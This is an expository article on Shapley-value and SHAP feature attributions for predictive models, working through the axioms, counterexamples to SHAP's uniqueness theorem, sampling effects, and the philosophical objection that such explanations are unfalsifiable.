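# The non-falsifiability objection to Shapley-value explanations of predictive models

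## How a rule for dividing payoffs came to explain predictions

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and machine-learning researchers later borrowed it to explain predictive models. A predictive model here means any function that turns input features into a number, such as a trained neural network, a regression equation or a simulator. A bank's model might turn an applicant's income, age and debts into a probability of default. A Shapley-value explanation takes one such output and gives each feature a share of it, positive or negative, as a measure of how much that feature contributed. Researchers call the resulting list of shares a feature attribution. The best-known method for producing these lists, SHAP, dates from 2017.

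Defenders of using Shapley values to explain predictions point out that only the Shapley value satisfies a short list of axioms, or formal requirements. Critics answer that the axioms hold whatever the model does, so satisfying them is no evidence that an attribution is right. They consider the explanations unfalsifiable because no observation could count against them.

### Games, coalitions and the Shapley value

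A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players, N = {1, …, n}, and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. This number is what the members of S could obtain by working together without anyone else. By convention, the empty coalition ∅ obtains nothing, so v(∅) = 0.

The value function is the only information about the players that the game uses. Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) explicitly assumes, following the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that this function represents the game adequately. The assumption is stronger than it looks when the players are features of a model, because whatever the value function leaves out about the model is also missing from the attribution. Shapley, who did not have models in mind, wanted to assign a number to the prospect of having to play a game, so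 that the theory could handle situations in which one game depends on another.

The rule works like this. Let the players enter a room one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the value rises when that player joins those already inside. Repeat for every possible order of entry and take each player's average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols, player i receives

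φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i.

Acharya and de Raaij (2026) explain in *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, that the average runs over orders so that a player is equally likely to join a coalition of any size, from nobody to everybody else. A plain average over coalitions would be simpler, but it would put nearly all its weight on those containing about half the players, because there are so many of them.

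Their notes include a small parliament in which three parties hold two, one and one seats, and a bill needs three of the four votes. A coalition has value 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one whenever it does not join first, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each small party gets 1/6. The large party therefore gets two thirds of the credit with half the seats. Results like this made the rule attractive because it credits players for what they change, which does not depend on size alone.

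### Two features, worked by hand

Shapley-value explanations treat a prediction as a game in which the features are the players and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose what to substitute for the unknown ones. A common choice is to average the output over the values they might have taken.

An example is the model f(a,b) = 2a + 4ab, where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The task is to explain its output of 6 at a = 1, b = 1.

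| Known features | Outputs still possible, equally likely | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 2, 6 | 4 |
| b = 1 | 0, 6 | 3 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 6 | 6 |

Two players can enter in two orders. If a enters first, it raises the value from 2 to 4, and b then raises it from 4 to 6, so each is credited with 2. If b enters first, it raises the value from 2 to 3, and a then raises it from 3 to 6, so b is credited with 1 and a with 3. Averaging over the two orders gives a Shapley value of 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b.

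The two shares add up to 4, which is the output of 6 minus the baseline of 2. The baseline is the model's expected output before either feature is known. (Game theory requires the empty coalition to have a value of 0, but here its value is 2. Subtracting 2 from every entry in the last column fixes this without changing either share.) Because a and b are independent, the averages are the same whether or not they take account of the known feature. With correlated features they differ, and whether to use "conditional" or "interventional" value functions is a separate dispute.

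### The four axioms

Modern lists usually have four axioms, though Shapley used three. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) states the four for games in general and then for features.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the full group's payoff minus the empty group's: Σφᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅). In the example, 2.5 + 1.5 = 6 − 2. Writers on neural networks often call this property completeness.

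Symmetry requires equal shares for interchangeable players. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

Under the null player axiom, a player who never changes the value of any coalition by joining it receives nothing: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.

Linearity, which some authors call additivity, concerns two games with the same players. If one adds their value functions v and w, coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game must equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

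The model 2a + 4ab illustrates all four axioms because it is a sum of two pieces. In 2a, feature b is a null player and gets 0, so by efficiency a gets the whole difference between the output of 2 and its average of 1, which is 1. In 4ab, the features are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. The output is 4 and its average is 1, so by efficiency the shares add up to 3, or 1.5 each. By linearity, the totals for the model are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for a and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 for b. Averaging over orders had to give these same numbers, since Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies the four axioms in every game.

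### From regression to single predictions

Statisticians arrived at the same arithmetic from a different problem, how to divide the variation explained by a linear regression among its predictors. There is one simple answer when the predictors are uncorrelated, but otherwise the share credited to each depends on which others are already in the equation. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the solution of averaging over all orders in which the predictors can be added to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold in 1980. Stufken noted its connection to the Shapley value in 1992. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, then started from the Shapley value and, in Grömping's word, "reinvented" the method.

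Grömping's article also considers a predictor that has a coefficient of zero, so that it adds nothing once the others are known, but is correlated with a predictor that does matter. Averaging over orders still gives it a positive share. Barry Feldman considered this disqualifying and proposed a different weighting of the orders that guarantees such a predictor nothing. Grömping was less sure, because a share seems fair if the predictor influences the outcome through the others, while zero seems fairer if it is merely a by-product of one of them. The same regression equation fits both cases, so it could not settle the disagreement over what a correct share would be. That disagreement existed well before anyone tried to explain a neural network.

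Regression importance divides up a model's success over a whole data set. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, divided up a single prediction instead, and the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with introducing this use of Shapley values. They objected to earlier methods that hid one feature at a time and watched the output. For example, a model that computes OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, so each input looks irrelevant, although they cannot both be irrelevant.

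Considering every coalition removes the problem. When both inputs are hidden and all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. Knowing either input, or both, raises it to 1, so the total gain is 1/4 and each input receives 1/8. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated such shares from interactions. An interaction is whatever a group of features adds beyond what its smaller groups already account for, and they divided each one equally among the features involved. They proved that this always gives the Shapley value. In the model 2a + 4ab, a alone adds 2, b alone adds 1, and the pair adds 4. The interaction is therefore 1, and splitting it equally gives 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b, as before. Because the number of coalitions doubles with every extra feature, they also gave a way to estimate the shares from a random sample of feature orders. By 2014 they had extended the approach from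 classifiers to regression models.

Three years later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature, with the sum approximating the model's output. For the worked example, SHAP gives 6 = 2 + 2.5 + 1.5. They argued that only Shapley values, among explanations of this form, meet requirements close to the classical axioms. They defined the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given the features in it, and offered faster ways to approximate the shares, most of which become simpler if one assumes that the features are independent.

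The same year, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced a related method, integrated gradients, based on the paper's own axioms, which include completeness. The method follows a straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. Each feature's attribution is the change in its value multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along this line.

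### Falsifiability, and why an explanation has no answer key

Sundararajan and his co-authors said they turned to axioms because they could not find a satisfactory way to test attributions by experiment. The non-falsifiability objection starts from that difficulty, and its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Karl Popper.

In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) contrasted Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If the 1919 expedition had found no such shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper then imagined a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain both men's behavior. Popper argued that this ability to fit every possible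 case, which admirers took as a strength, was the theories' weakness because no case could refute them.

Popper's chapter *Falsifiability*, from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines a theory as falsifiable if at least one possible observation report contradicts it. He called such reports the theory's potential falsifiers. A falsifiable theory isn't necessarily false, since it can rule out many observations and still survive every test. A statement with no potential falsifiers, such as "Twice two is four", can still have value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought unfalsifiable claims could play an important role in science and philosophy.

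Popper added that the wording of a system of statements does not always show whether it is empirical, since its defenders may treat its laws as definitions and explain away every conflict with observation. Whether the system is empirical depends on how they respond when a test goes badly. Statements about Shapley values have the same ambiguity. "Feature a contributed 2.5" can be shorthand for the result of a calculation, in which case only an arithmetical error could make it wrong. If someone offers it as new information about how the model behaves, it should rule something out.

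Predictions are usually easy to test. The bank's model gives a probability of default, and once the loans have run their course, the bank compares its forecasts with what borrowers did. But no later event shows whether 30 per cent of a forecast was due to income. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) identifies this as the basic difficulty in evaluating explanations, which lack the ground truth (a correct answer known independently) that prediction tasks have.

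A good explanation of a model should report what the model learned, even if the model learned the wrong thing, so the features that really cause the outcome are not a reliable standard for judging the explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features responsible for the true label from those that influence the model's prediction, and most evaluations of explanation methods focus on the latter. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered this problem with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, in which their method credited pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The method may have been wrong, or the network may have used the leaf as a clue. If the network did use the leaf, checking the attribution against a human-drawn box around the butterfly would count a correct result as a mistake.

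Full knowledge of the model does not close the gap either. The function 2a + 4ab has four possible inputs, and anyone can write down all four outputs, but they do not determine how to divide the 4 units between a and b. Crediting each feature with what it adds on its own gives 2 and 1. Crediting each with what is lost when it is hidden gives 3 and 2. Shapley's rule gives 2.5 and 1.5, and is the only one of the three whose shares add up to 4. All three pairs are calculated correctly from the same coalition values, so rechecking the model's outputs cannot show which is the correct explanation.

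## The case from the axioms

The same prediction can be split among features in several ways, all calculated correctly, so choosing between them requires something other than the model's outputs. Defenders of Shapley values think the axioms are enough to make that choice. They argue that there are no known correct attributions to test a method against, but that people can agree in advance on properties any sensible attribution should have, and only the Shapley value has them all. Anyone who accepts those properties is therefore committed to the Shapley value, whatever numbers it produces.

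Game theorists have justified the Shapley value on normative grounds from the start. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes the normative approach, which states goals as axioms and works out what follows from them, from a descriptive one, which predicts what players will end up with. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, points out that the normative approach has a practical advantage for explanations, because users can judge the method by its axioms without having to understand the formula.

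An advantage of arguing from axioms is that researchers can choose them before seeing any attributions, which protects them from preferring a method because its plots look right. Anyone who proposes a different rule also has to say which axiom it breaks and why that is acceptable. Even some critics of the Shapley value accept the argument's starting point. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that the usual axioms do little to justify using it to explain models, but they agree that the absence of ground truth limits what experiments can settle, so theory has to guide the choice of method.

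### What each axiom buys

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 20 per cent chance of default, against an average of 8 per cent. The efficiency axiom sets the scale of the features' shares by making them add up to the difference, 12 percentage points. Without it, a reader told that income contributed 3 points could not tell whether that was a quarter of the difference or a tenth.

Symmetry keeps arbitrary facts about the data out of the explanation. If income and debts make the same difference to every coalition, income can't receive more credit just because it is in the first column of the spreadsheet.

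The null player axiom gives zero attribution to any feature that never changes the value of a coalition. However, a feature that the model ignores can still change a coalition's value if it is correlated with one that the model uses and the value function accounts for the correlation.

Linearity is useful because many models are sums or averages of simpler ones. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Linearity guarantees that the attribution for the forest is the average of the attributions for the trees.

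Lundberg and Lee replaced linearity with a property they called consistency. If the bank retrains its model and income then adds at least as much to every coalition as before, consistency guarantees that income's share does not fall. Without this property, a method could assign a feature less importance than before even though the model now relies on it more.

### The missing condition in Lundberg and Lee's theorem

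The uniqueness theorem in the SHAP paper has three conditions: consistency, local accuracy (another name for efficiency) and missingness, which requires zero attribution for any feature absent from the input. Lundberg and Lee based the theorem on Young's 1985 result that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the property they renamed consistency. They left symmetry out because they believed consistency implied it.

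The three conditions do not single out the Shapley value. Aaron Fisher proves in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that many other rules meet them. One such rule puts the features in any fixed order and credits each with what it adds to the output when it joins the features before it. The credits add up to the output minus the baseline, so local accuracy holds. If a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in a new model as it did in the old one, it also adds at least as much at its place in this order, so consistency holds too. The same reasoning covers any weighted average over orders, and the Shapley value is the case in which all the weights are equal.

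Van Batenburg gives a counterexample with two features. Each is worth 1 alone, and together they are worth 3. They are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives them 1.5 each, but an explanation that follows a single order gives one of them 2 and the other 1 while meeting all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. (The 4ab part of the earlier worked example has exactly these coalition values, once its baseline of 1 is subtracted.)

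Fisher and van Batenburg trace the error to the same step of the proof, where Lundberg and Lee exchange two features and assume that the explanation stays the same. This amounts to assuming that the features' names cannot matter. Game theorists call that condition anonymity, and Fisher notes that it is stronger than symmetry, the condition the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

Restoring symmetry fixes this, but the axiom must be worded carefully. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the model but one is absent from the input. Missingness gives the absent feature an attribution of zero. If symmetry applies to both, the other must also get zero, leaving no feature to account for the output. Van Batenburg avoids this contradiction by applying symmetry and consistency only to features that are present. He then proves that the Shapley value is the only explanation that satisfies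 all four conditions.

The mathematics of SHAP still holds, but its users now have to defend symmetry, and Fisher doubts that symmetry is always desirable. For example, a doctor who suspects a broken arm feels for pain and swelling, then orders an x-ray. The doctor learns a lot from the physical examination if it comes first and almost nothing if it comes after the x-ray. It nearly always comes first in practice, but SHAP gives half the weight to the reverse order, so it can understate how useful the examination is.

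In Fisher's other example, which uses made-up probabilities, a health worker has a fever, no cough and a positive swab test for COVID-19. Together, these facts raise the estimated probability of infection from 10 to 98 per cent. The fever's share of the increase is about 7 percentage points when averaged over all six orders in which the facts can be added, and 10 when averaged over only the two orders in which the swab comes last. The three shares add up to 88 percentage points either way.

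Fisher argues that in a business partnership, one can subtract the cost of recruiting each partner from the proceeds, after which the order of recruitment is arbitrary. One cannot similarly subtract the cost of an x-ray from a probability. Equal weights still seem a reasonable default, as Fisher says, for somebody debugging a model with no particular order in mind. But somebody studying how a diagnosis unfolds in a clinic needs an answer that reflects the order of the tests, which equal weights don't give.

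### Why additivity is convenient rather than innocent

Additivity is a weak spot in the classical list of axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, report that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the other conditions. The players of a combined game may not treat it as two separate games. A player with a strong position in one game might use it as a threat in the other, so the prospect of playing both need not be worth the sum of the two prospects.

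The worry about threats doesn't carry over to models, because features can't make them. If v(S) is an expected output, each coalition's value for the sum of two models is the sum of its values for the two models. Kumar and colleagues object instead that additivity suits some kinds of model much better than others.

They begin with what happens when one drops the axiom. Consider a rule that gives null players nothing and divides the whole payoff equally among everybody else. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and it is nearly useless. In a linear model, a feature with an enormous effect would get the same share as one with a tiny effect. The Shapley value does far better here. If the features are independent, feature i receives

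βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]),

its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its own average. Most people would give that answer without any game theory.

If a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with an average of 0, its expected output is 0 whenever any feature is unknown. Only the full coalition has any value, so the Shapley value divides the output equally. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value is as uninformative about this model as the equal-shares rule is about a linear one, at least for a reader who wants to know which input change would move the prediction most.

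A defender can reply that equal shares are right, because hiding any one of the three features brings the expected output down to 0. That is a fair description of the model, but it doesn't tell the reader what they wanted to know.

Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and consistency, without assuming additivity. This answers the objection that additivity is an odd requirement. It does not solve the problem with the product model, because the resulting rule is still the Shapley value.

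### Weber and Harsanyi sets

If symmetry and additivity are both open to question, many rules remain without them. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families that satisfy efficiency.

The Weber set generalizes the picture of players entering a room. Instead of treating all orders as equally likely, one chooses a probability p(π) for each order π. Player j then receives the expected value of what j adds:

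φⱼ = Σ p(π) × [ v(players up to and including j in π) − v(players before j in π) ],

where the sum runs over all orders. Within any one order the additions sum to v(N) − v(∅), so their weighted average does too. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value. Fisher's alternatives to SHAP all belong to this family.

The Harsanyi set starts from the interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided equally, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. One chooses weights λⱼ(S) that say what fraction of each coalition's dividend d(S) goes to each member. The weights can't be negative, they add up to 1 within each coalition, and players outside the coalition get none of its dividend. Player j receives

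φⱼ = Σ λⱼ(S) d(S),

summed over the coalitions that contain j. Equal division within every coalition gives the Shapley value again. For the model 2a + 4ab, either family allows a to receive anything from 2 to 3, with b taking the rest of the 4 units.

In *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, Weber gives a reason to weight all player orders equally in voting games, as the Shapley value does. He interprets the weights as players' beliefs about how coalitions will form. The beliefs implied by the rival Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, are incompatible with one another, and its values jump abruptly in some games with a few large voters and many small ones. Weber takes such results to count against every value except Shapley's. But features have no beliefs about coalitions, so in a model the weights can only express what the analyst knows or wants. Equal probabilities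 assume the least about the order in which features are added, which makes them a good default when the analyst has no basis for choosing others.

Analysts often know something about which features cause others. Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 adding causes before their effects, so that a feature gets no credit for information its cause has already supplied. Kumar and colleagues consider this only a partial improvement, because the attributions then become sensitive to how much the analyst knows about the causes.

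Another case concerns features that the model does not use. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider a model that adds two independent features, X₁ and X₂, while a third, X₃, is unused but correlated with X₁. When the variance of the output is divided among the features, the Shapley value gives X₃ a share of ρ²/4, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8 that is 16 per cent, all of it taken from X₁'s share. Proportional marginal effects, a different efficient rule, gives X₃ nothing and the other two half each. Feldman wanted something similar for regression. The null player axiom doesn't require X₃'s share to be zero, because X₃ carries information about X₁ and so changes the value of coalitions.

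Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that efficiency is the only axiom an explanation needs, since it ties the shares to the quantity being explained. They add that the axioms govern only how one combines the coalition values. The formula does not correct a badly chosen value function, and every axiom still holds.

### What sampling does to the guarantees

The axioms also characterize only the exact Shapley value, as Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) point out in *Shapley values for feature selection*, but the numbers users see are often estimates. With 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions, so software often estimates the shares from a sample.

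How much is lost depends on the sampling method. One common approach draws some orders at random and averages what each feature adds. The estimate still satisfies efficiency, because efficiency holds within every order, and it still gives a null player exactly zero. But it may violate symmetry. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, and a sample of a thousand will usually give interchangeable features different values. The estimate in effect weights the orders unequally, which is one of the rules that Lundberg and Lee's original theorem failed to exclude.

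SHAP's general-purpose estimator uses a regression to find the shares whose sums come closest to the coalition values, giving the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. If the regression includes every coalition, the shares are the exact Shapley values. If it includes only a sample of coalitions, a constraint on the total preserves efficiency, but even the null player axiom can fail.

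A small example shows this. Suppose that features 1 and 2 are worth 1 together and nothing separately, and that feature 3 never changes anything. The exact shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the sample consists of the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, all of which have value 0, the best-fitting shares are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives half the credit to feature 3 even though it has no effect.

In practice, users would sample more than three coalitions, and the errors shrink as the sample grows. Rozemberczki and colleagues review formal bounds on the error from sampling feature orders. They also report Covert and colleagues' finding that SHAP's regression estimator has a small bias but varies much less from sample to sample than an unbiased version. With sampling, the axioms hold only approximately, so a user who cites them also needs evidence about the size of the error. For a model with few features,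 this is easy to get by computing the exact shares and comparing them with the estimates.

### When the axioms work against the purpose

Fryer and colleagues go further and argue that for some purposes even the exact Shapley value is the wrong quantity to use. They study feature selection, or choosing a smaller set of inputs that still supports a good model. Many people keep the features with the highest Shapley values, and some cite the axioms as a guarantee.

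One of the paper's counterexamples has three features, and v(S) measures how well a model performs with only the features in S.

| Features in the model | Performance |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10 |

Feature 1 is worthless alone but raises any model it joins to maximum performance. Features 2 and 3 duplicate each other. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so someone who keeps the two highest-ranked features will keep 2 and 3, and performance will drop from 10 to 7. Either of the other pairs would keep it at 10.

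The axioms contribute to this result. Symmetry gives the duplicates equal shares, even though someone who keeps one has no use for the other. The Shapley weights also base a third of feature 1's score on its failure when used alone, which is irrelevant to anyone who would never use it alone. Efficiency makes the shares add up to the performance of the full model. Some performance measures penalize extra features, so a smaller model can score higher than the full one, and the shares then add up to less than the best available result.

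The defenders' argument depends on the axioms describing properties that any sensible attribution must have. Fryer and colleagues found that for feature selection, a sensible purpose, a ranking with all these properties leads to poor choices. This suggests that the axioms should be chosen to suit the purpose. Their finding does not show that Shapley values misdescribe a finished prediction, where nobody is choosing which features to drop.

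Researchers who study the inner layers of neural networks have disagreed about efficiency, also called completeness. Some of them wanted to measure how strongly a variable in one layer influences a variable in a later one, and chose integrated gradients on axiomatic grounds. Four fairly standard requirements, including completeness, narrow the choice to methods that follow a path from the baseline to the actual values. These researchers added a fifth, that the attributions should behave sensibly when the same layer is described in different coordinates, and argued that this singles out the straight path.

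A sceptic argued that nobody needs completeness and that no reasonable method can deliver it, for neural networks or for attribution in general. The proponents replied that attributions need some kind of bound, and that without one they hardly seem to be attributions. Both sides said they were not very confident. The proponents later gave up completeness themselves when they summarized a whole data set. They took the root mean square of the attributions for individual inputs, and found the results workable even though they no longer add up to the output.

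The two sides may have different aims. Completeness is hard to do without if the aim is to divide a total, as a bank does when it tells an applicant how the 12 extra percentage points arose. Someone who only wants to know how much hiding each feature would change the output of 2a + 4ab can report 3 for a and 2 for b, and has no reason to shrink those numbers to make them add up to 4.

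## The objection that nothing could show an attribution wrong

People who disagree about completeness can still agree that axioms are the right thing to argue about. The non-falsifiability objection challenges that shared assumption. No single author has stated all of it. Its parts come from philosophers of science, critics of Shapley values and critics of explanation research in general, and they fit together like this:

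1. Evidence supports a claim about a model only if some possible observation would count against the claim.
2. The axioms restrict how a rule assigns numbers to a game, and the Shapley value satisfies them for every model.
3. Users choose the value function, the baseline and the set of features, so they can blame those choices whenever an attribution seems to fit the model badly.
4. Therefore, the fact that an attribution satisfies the axioms is no evidence that it explains the model.

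### Claims that could turn out wrong

The idea behind the first premise is Popper's, although he thought that tests could refute a theory but never support it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo turned his idea into a standard for when a test does support a claim. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it, a claim gains credibility by passing what Mayo calls a severe test, one that would probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one.

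Checking that the shares in a SHAP explanation add up to the output minus the baseline can catch a software bug, but it is not a severe test of the explanation. Every efficient rule, meaning one whose shares always add up to that difference, passes the check on every model. This includes rules nobody would defend, such as giving the whole difference to whichever feature comes first in the spreadsheet.

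One difficulty with the premise is that Popper's criterion does not directly cover claims about probabilities, as *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) notes. Mayo's version can be applied to them, because it only requires that the test would probably have found a flaw if there were one.

A better answer is that the premise does not apply to a Shapley value offered only as shorthand for a calculation. But people use attributions for more than that. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, calls for criteria of falsifiability because people use explanations to decide who is accountable for a mistake, and a wrong explanation could lead them to blame someone who had no part in it. Anyone who uses an attribution this way is making a claim about what happened, and the premise applies to that claim.

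### Why the axioms fit every model

The second premise is hardly controversial. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which criticizes SHAP, points out that different value functions give different Shapley values, all of which satisfy the axioms.

The proof of Shapley's theorem shows why the axioms allow only one set of shares for each game. It uses simple games called unanimity games, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. In the unanimity game for a group T, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains everyone in T and 0 otherwise. The null player axiom gives players outside T nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with weights called Harsanyi dividends, so linearity fixes the shares in every game.

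The proof holds wherever the coalition values come from. Even values chosen by rolling dice would produce Shapley values that satisfy all four axioms.

The best answer to this premise is that a method can fail the axioms, so checking it against them is a real test. For example, Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks, applies the Shapley rule one layer at a time. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that this loses the guarantee of satisfying the axioms. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. But if the network first multiplies x₂ by x₃ and then by x₁, the layer-by-layer calculation gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1/4 to each of the others. A network that computed the same product by multiplying a different pair first would get different attributions.

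This is a good reason to distrust Deep SHAP, at least for anyone who accepts the axioms, but the test checks methods against one list of requirements, and other lists are possible. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes that when two features become indistinguishable, their attributions should converge, and proves that exact Shapley values can violate this. Suppose a model reads only one of two nearly identical columns. A value function that ignores the correlation gives that column all the credit, however similar the other one is. That answer will satisfy someone who wants to know which column the model reads, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know what information the model relies on.

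### Many splits of the same four outputs

The model f(a,b) = 2a + 4ab shows what the axioms settle and what the model settles. Its behavior is completely known.

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

The output is 6 and the baseline is 2, so there are again 4 units to divide between features a and b. Let p be the weight given to the order in which a enters first. In that order, a and b each add 2. In the other order, a adds 3 and b adds 1. Feature a therefore receives 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, and b receives 1 + p.

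| Weight p on "a first" | Share of a | Share of b | Efficiency, linearity, null player | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| 3/4 | 2.25 | 1.75 | yes | no |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | yes | no |

All these splits use the same four outputs. They are all efficient because each is a weighted average over orders. Null players get nothing because they add nothing in either order, and linearity holds because the shares are fixed combinations of coalition values. Only the symmetry requirement rules out every split except 2.5 and 1.5.

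Symmetry fixes p at 1/2 indirectly. In this game, a adds 2 on its own and b adds 1, so the features are not interchangeable and the axiom does not directly restrict their shares. It matters only because linearity lets one split the model into 2a and 4ab. The features are interchangeable in 4ab, where the weighted rule gives 2 − p to a and 1 + p to b, and these shares are equal only if p is 1/2. The attribution for f therefore follows from a decision about how to treat a different model, 4ab, and a commitment to use the same p for both, while no output of f has any bearing on p.

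Equal weights may still be a sensible default, but that is an argument for a convention. It isn't an observation about the model.

The example also shows a limit to the objection. In every row, a gets at least as much as b, so that comparison does not depend on symmetry. The shares vary by 1 unit, the size of the interaction between the features. (Negative weights would allow more extreme splits, but then a feature's share could fall when it added more to a coalition, which violates consistency.) If the model had been 2a + 4b, with no interaction, every row would have been the same. The more a model's features interact, the more the attribution depends on symmetry.

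### Choices that can absorb a misfit

The third premise combines complaints from several critics. Among them, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanation research should work on its foundations before inventing more methods. They object that many methods have free parameters whose meaning nobody has specified. Their examples do not include Shapley values, but the choice of baseline raises a similar problem. If the baseline is the input a = 0, b = 0 instead of the average, the shares of the output of 6 become 4 and 2.

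Kumar and colleagues show that even the list of features is a choice by adding a feature that always equals an existing one. Suppose the data for 2a + 4ab include a third column, c, that always equals b, and the value function accounts for this. Once b or c is known, the other adds nothing.

| Features in the game | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2.5 | 1.5 | not included |
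| a, b and c | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model gives the same output for every input that can occur, but b's share has fallen by more than half. Together, b and c get 1.33, less than b had alone. Kumar and colleagues imagine that b is a sensitive characteristic, such as race, and c is a seemingly neutral substitute. Two auditors of the same function would then report different numbers if only one of them counted c as a player.

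An analyst who dislikes one of these results can switch to another without breaking an axiom. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described something similar in science. Supporters of a research program shield its hard core from refutation by revising a protective belt of other hypotheses when a test fails. The Shapley formula could serve as a hard core, with the value function, baseline and feature list as the belt.

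However, almost every scientific test relies on background assumptions that could be blamed for a failed prediction. Researchers usually address this by fixing the assumptions before looking at the results. An analyst using Shapley values can do the same by writing down the value function, baseline and features in advance, along with what the attribution is supposed to imply about the model. If that implication proves false, the analyst can no longer explain the failure away by changing the settings. The temptation to do so is a serious problem where users pick settings without knowing what they mean, but it does not make attributions unfalsifiable in principle.

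### What satisfying the axioms does show

Moshkovitz and colleagues state a similar conclusion. Their checklist for papers on explanation methods lists "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a common pitfall. Kumar and colleagues also advise against relying on notions of mathematical correctness.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) suggests a more modest role for axioms. It proposes its own axioms, which concern the model's function instead of the game, and treats them as descriptions of how a method is guaranteed to behave, not as conditions that every valuable explanation must meet.

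A reader can use a guarantee of this kind to learn something about the model. Suppose the value function ignores correlations between features, and b has a share of 1.5. If the model never used b, revealing b would not change the value of any coalition, and the null player axiom would give it zero. So a correctly calculated share of 1.5 means that the model uses b. Anyone can check this by changing b alone and looking for a change in the output. But a share of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature. In a linear model with independent features, a feature at its average value gets zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

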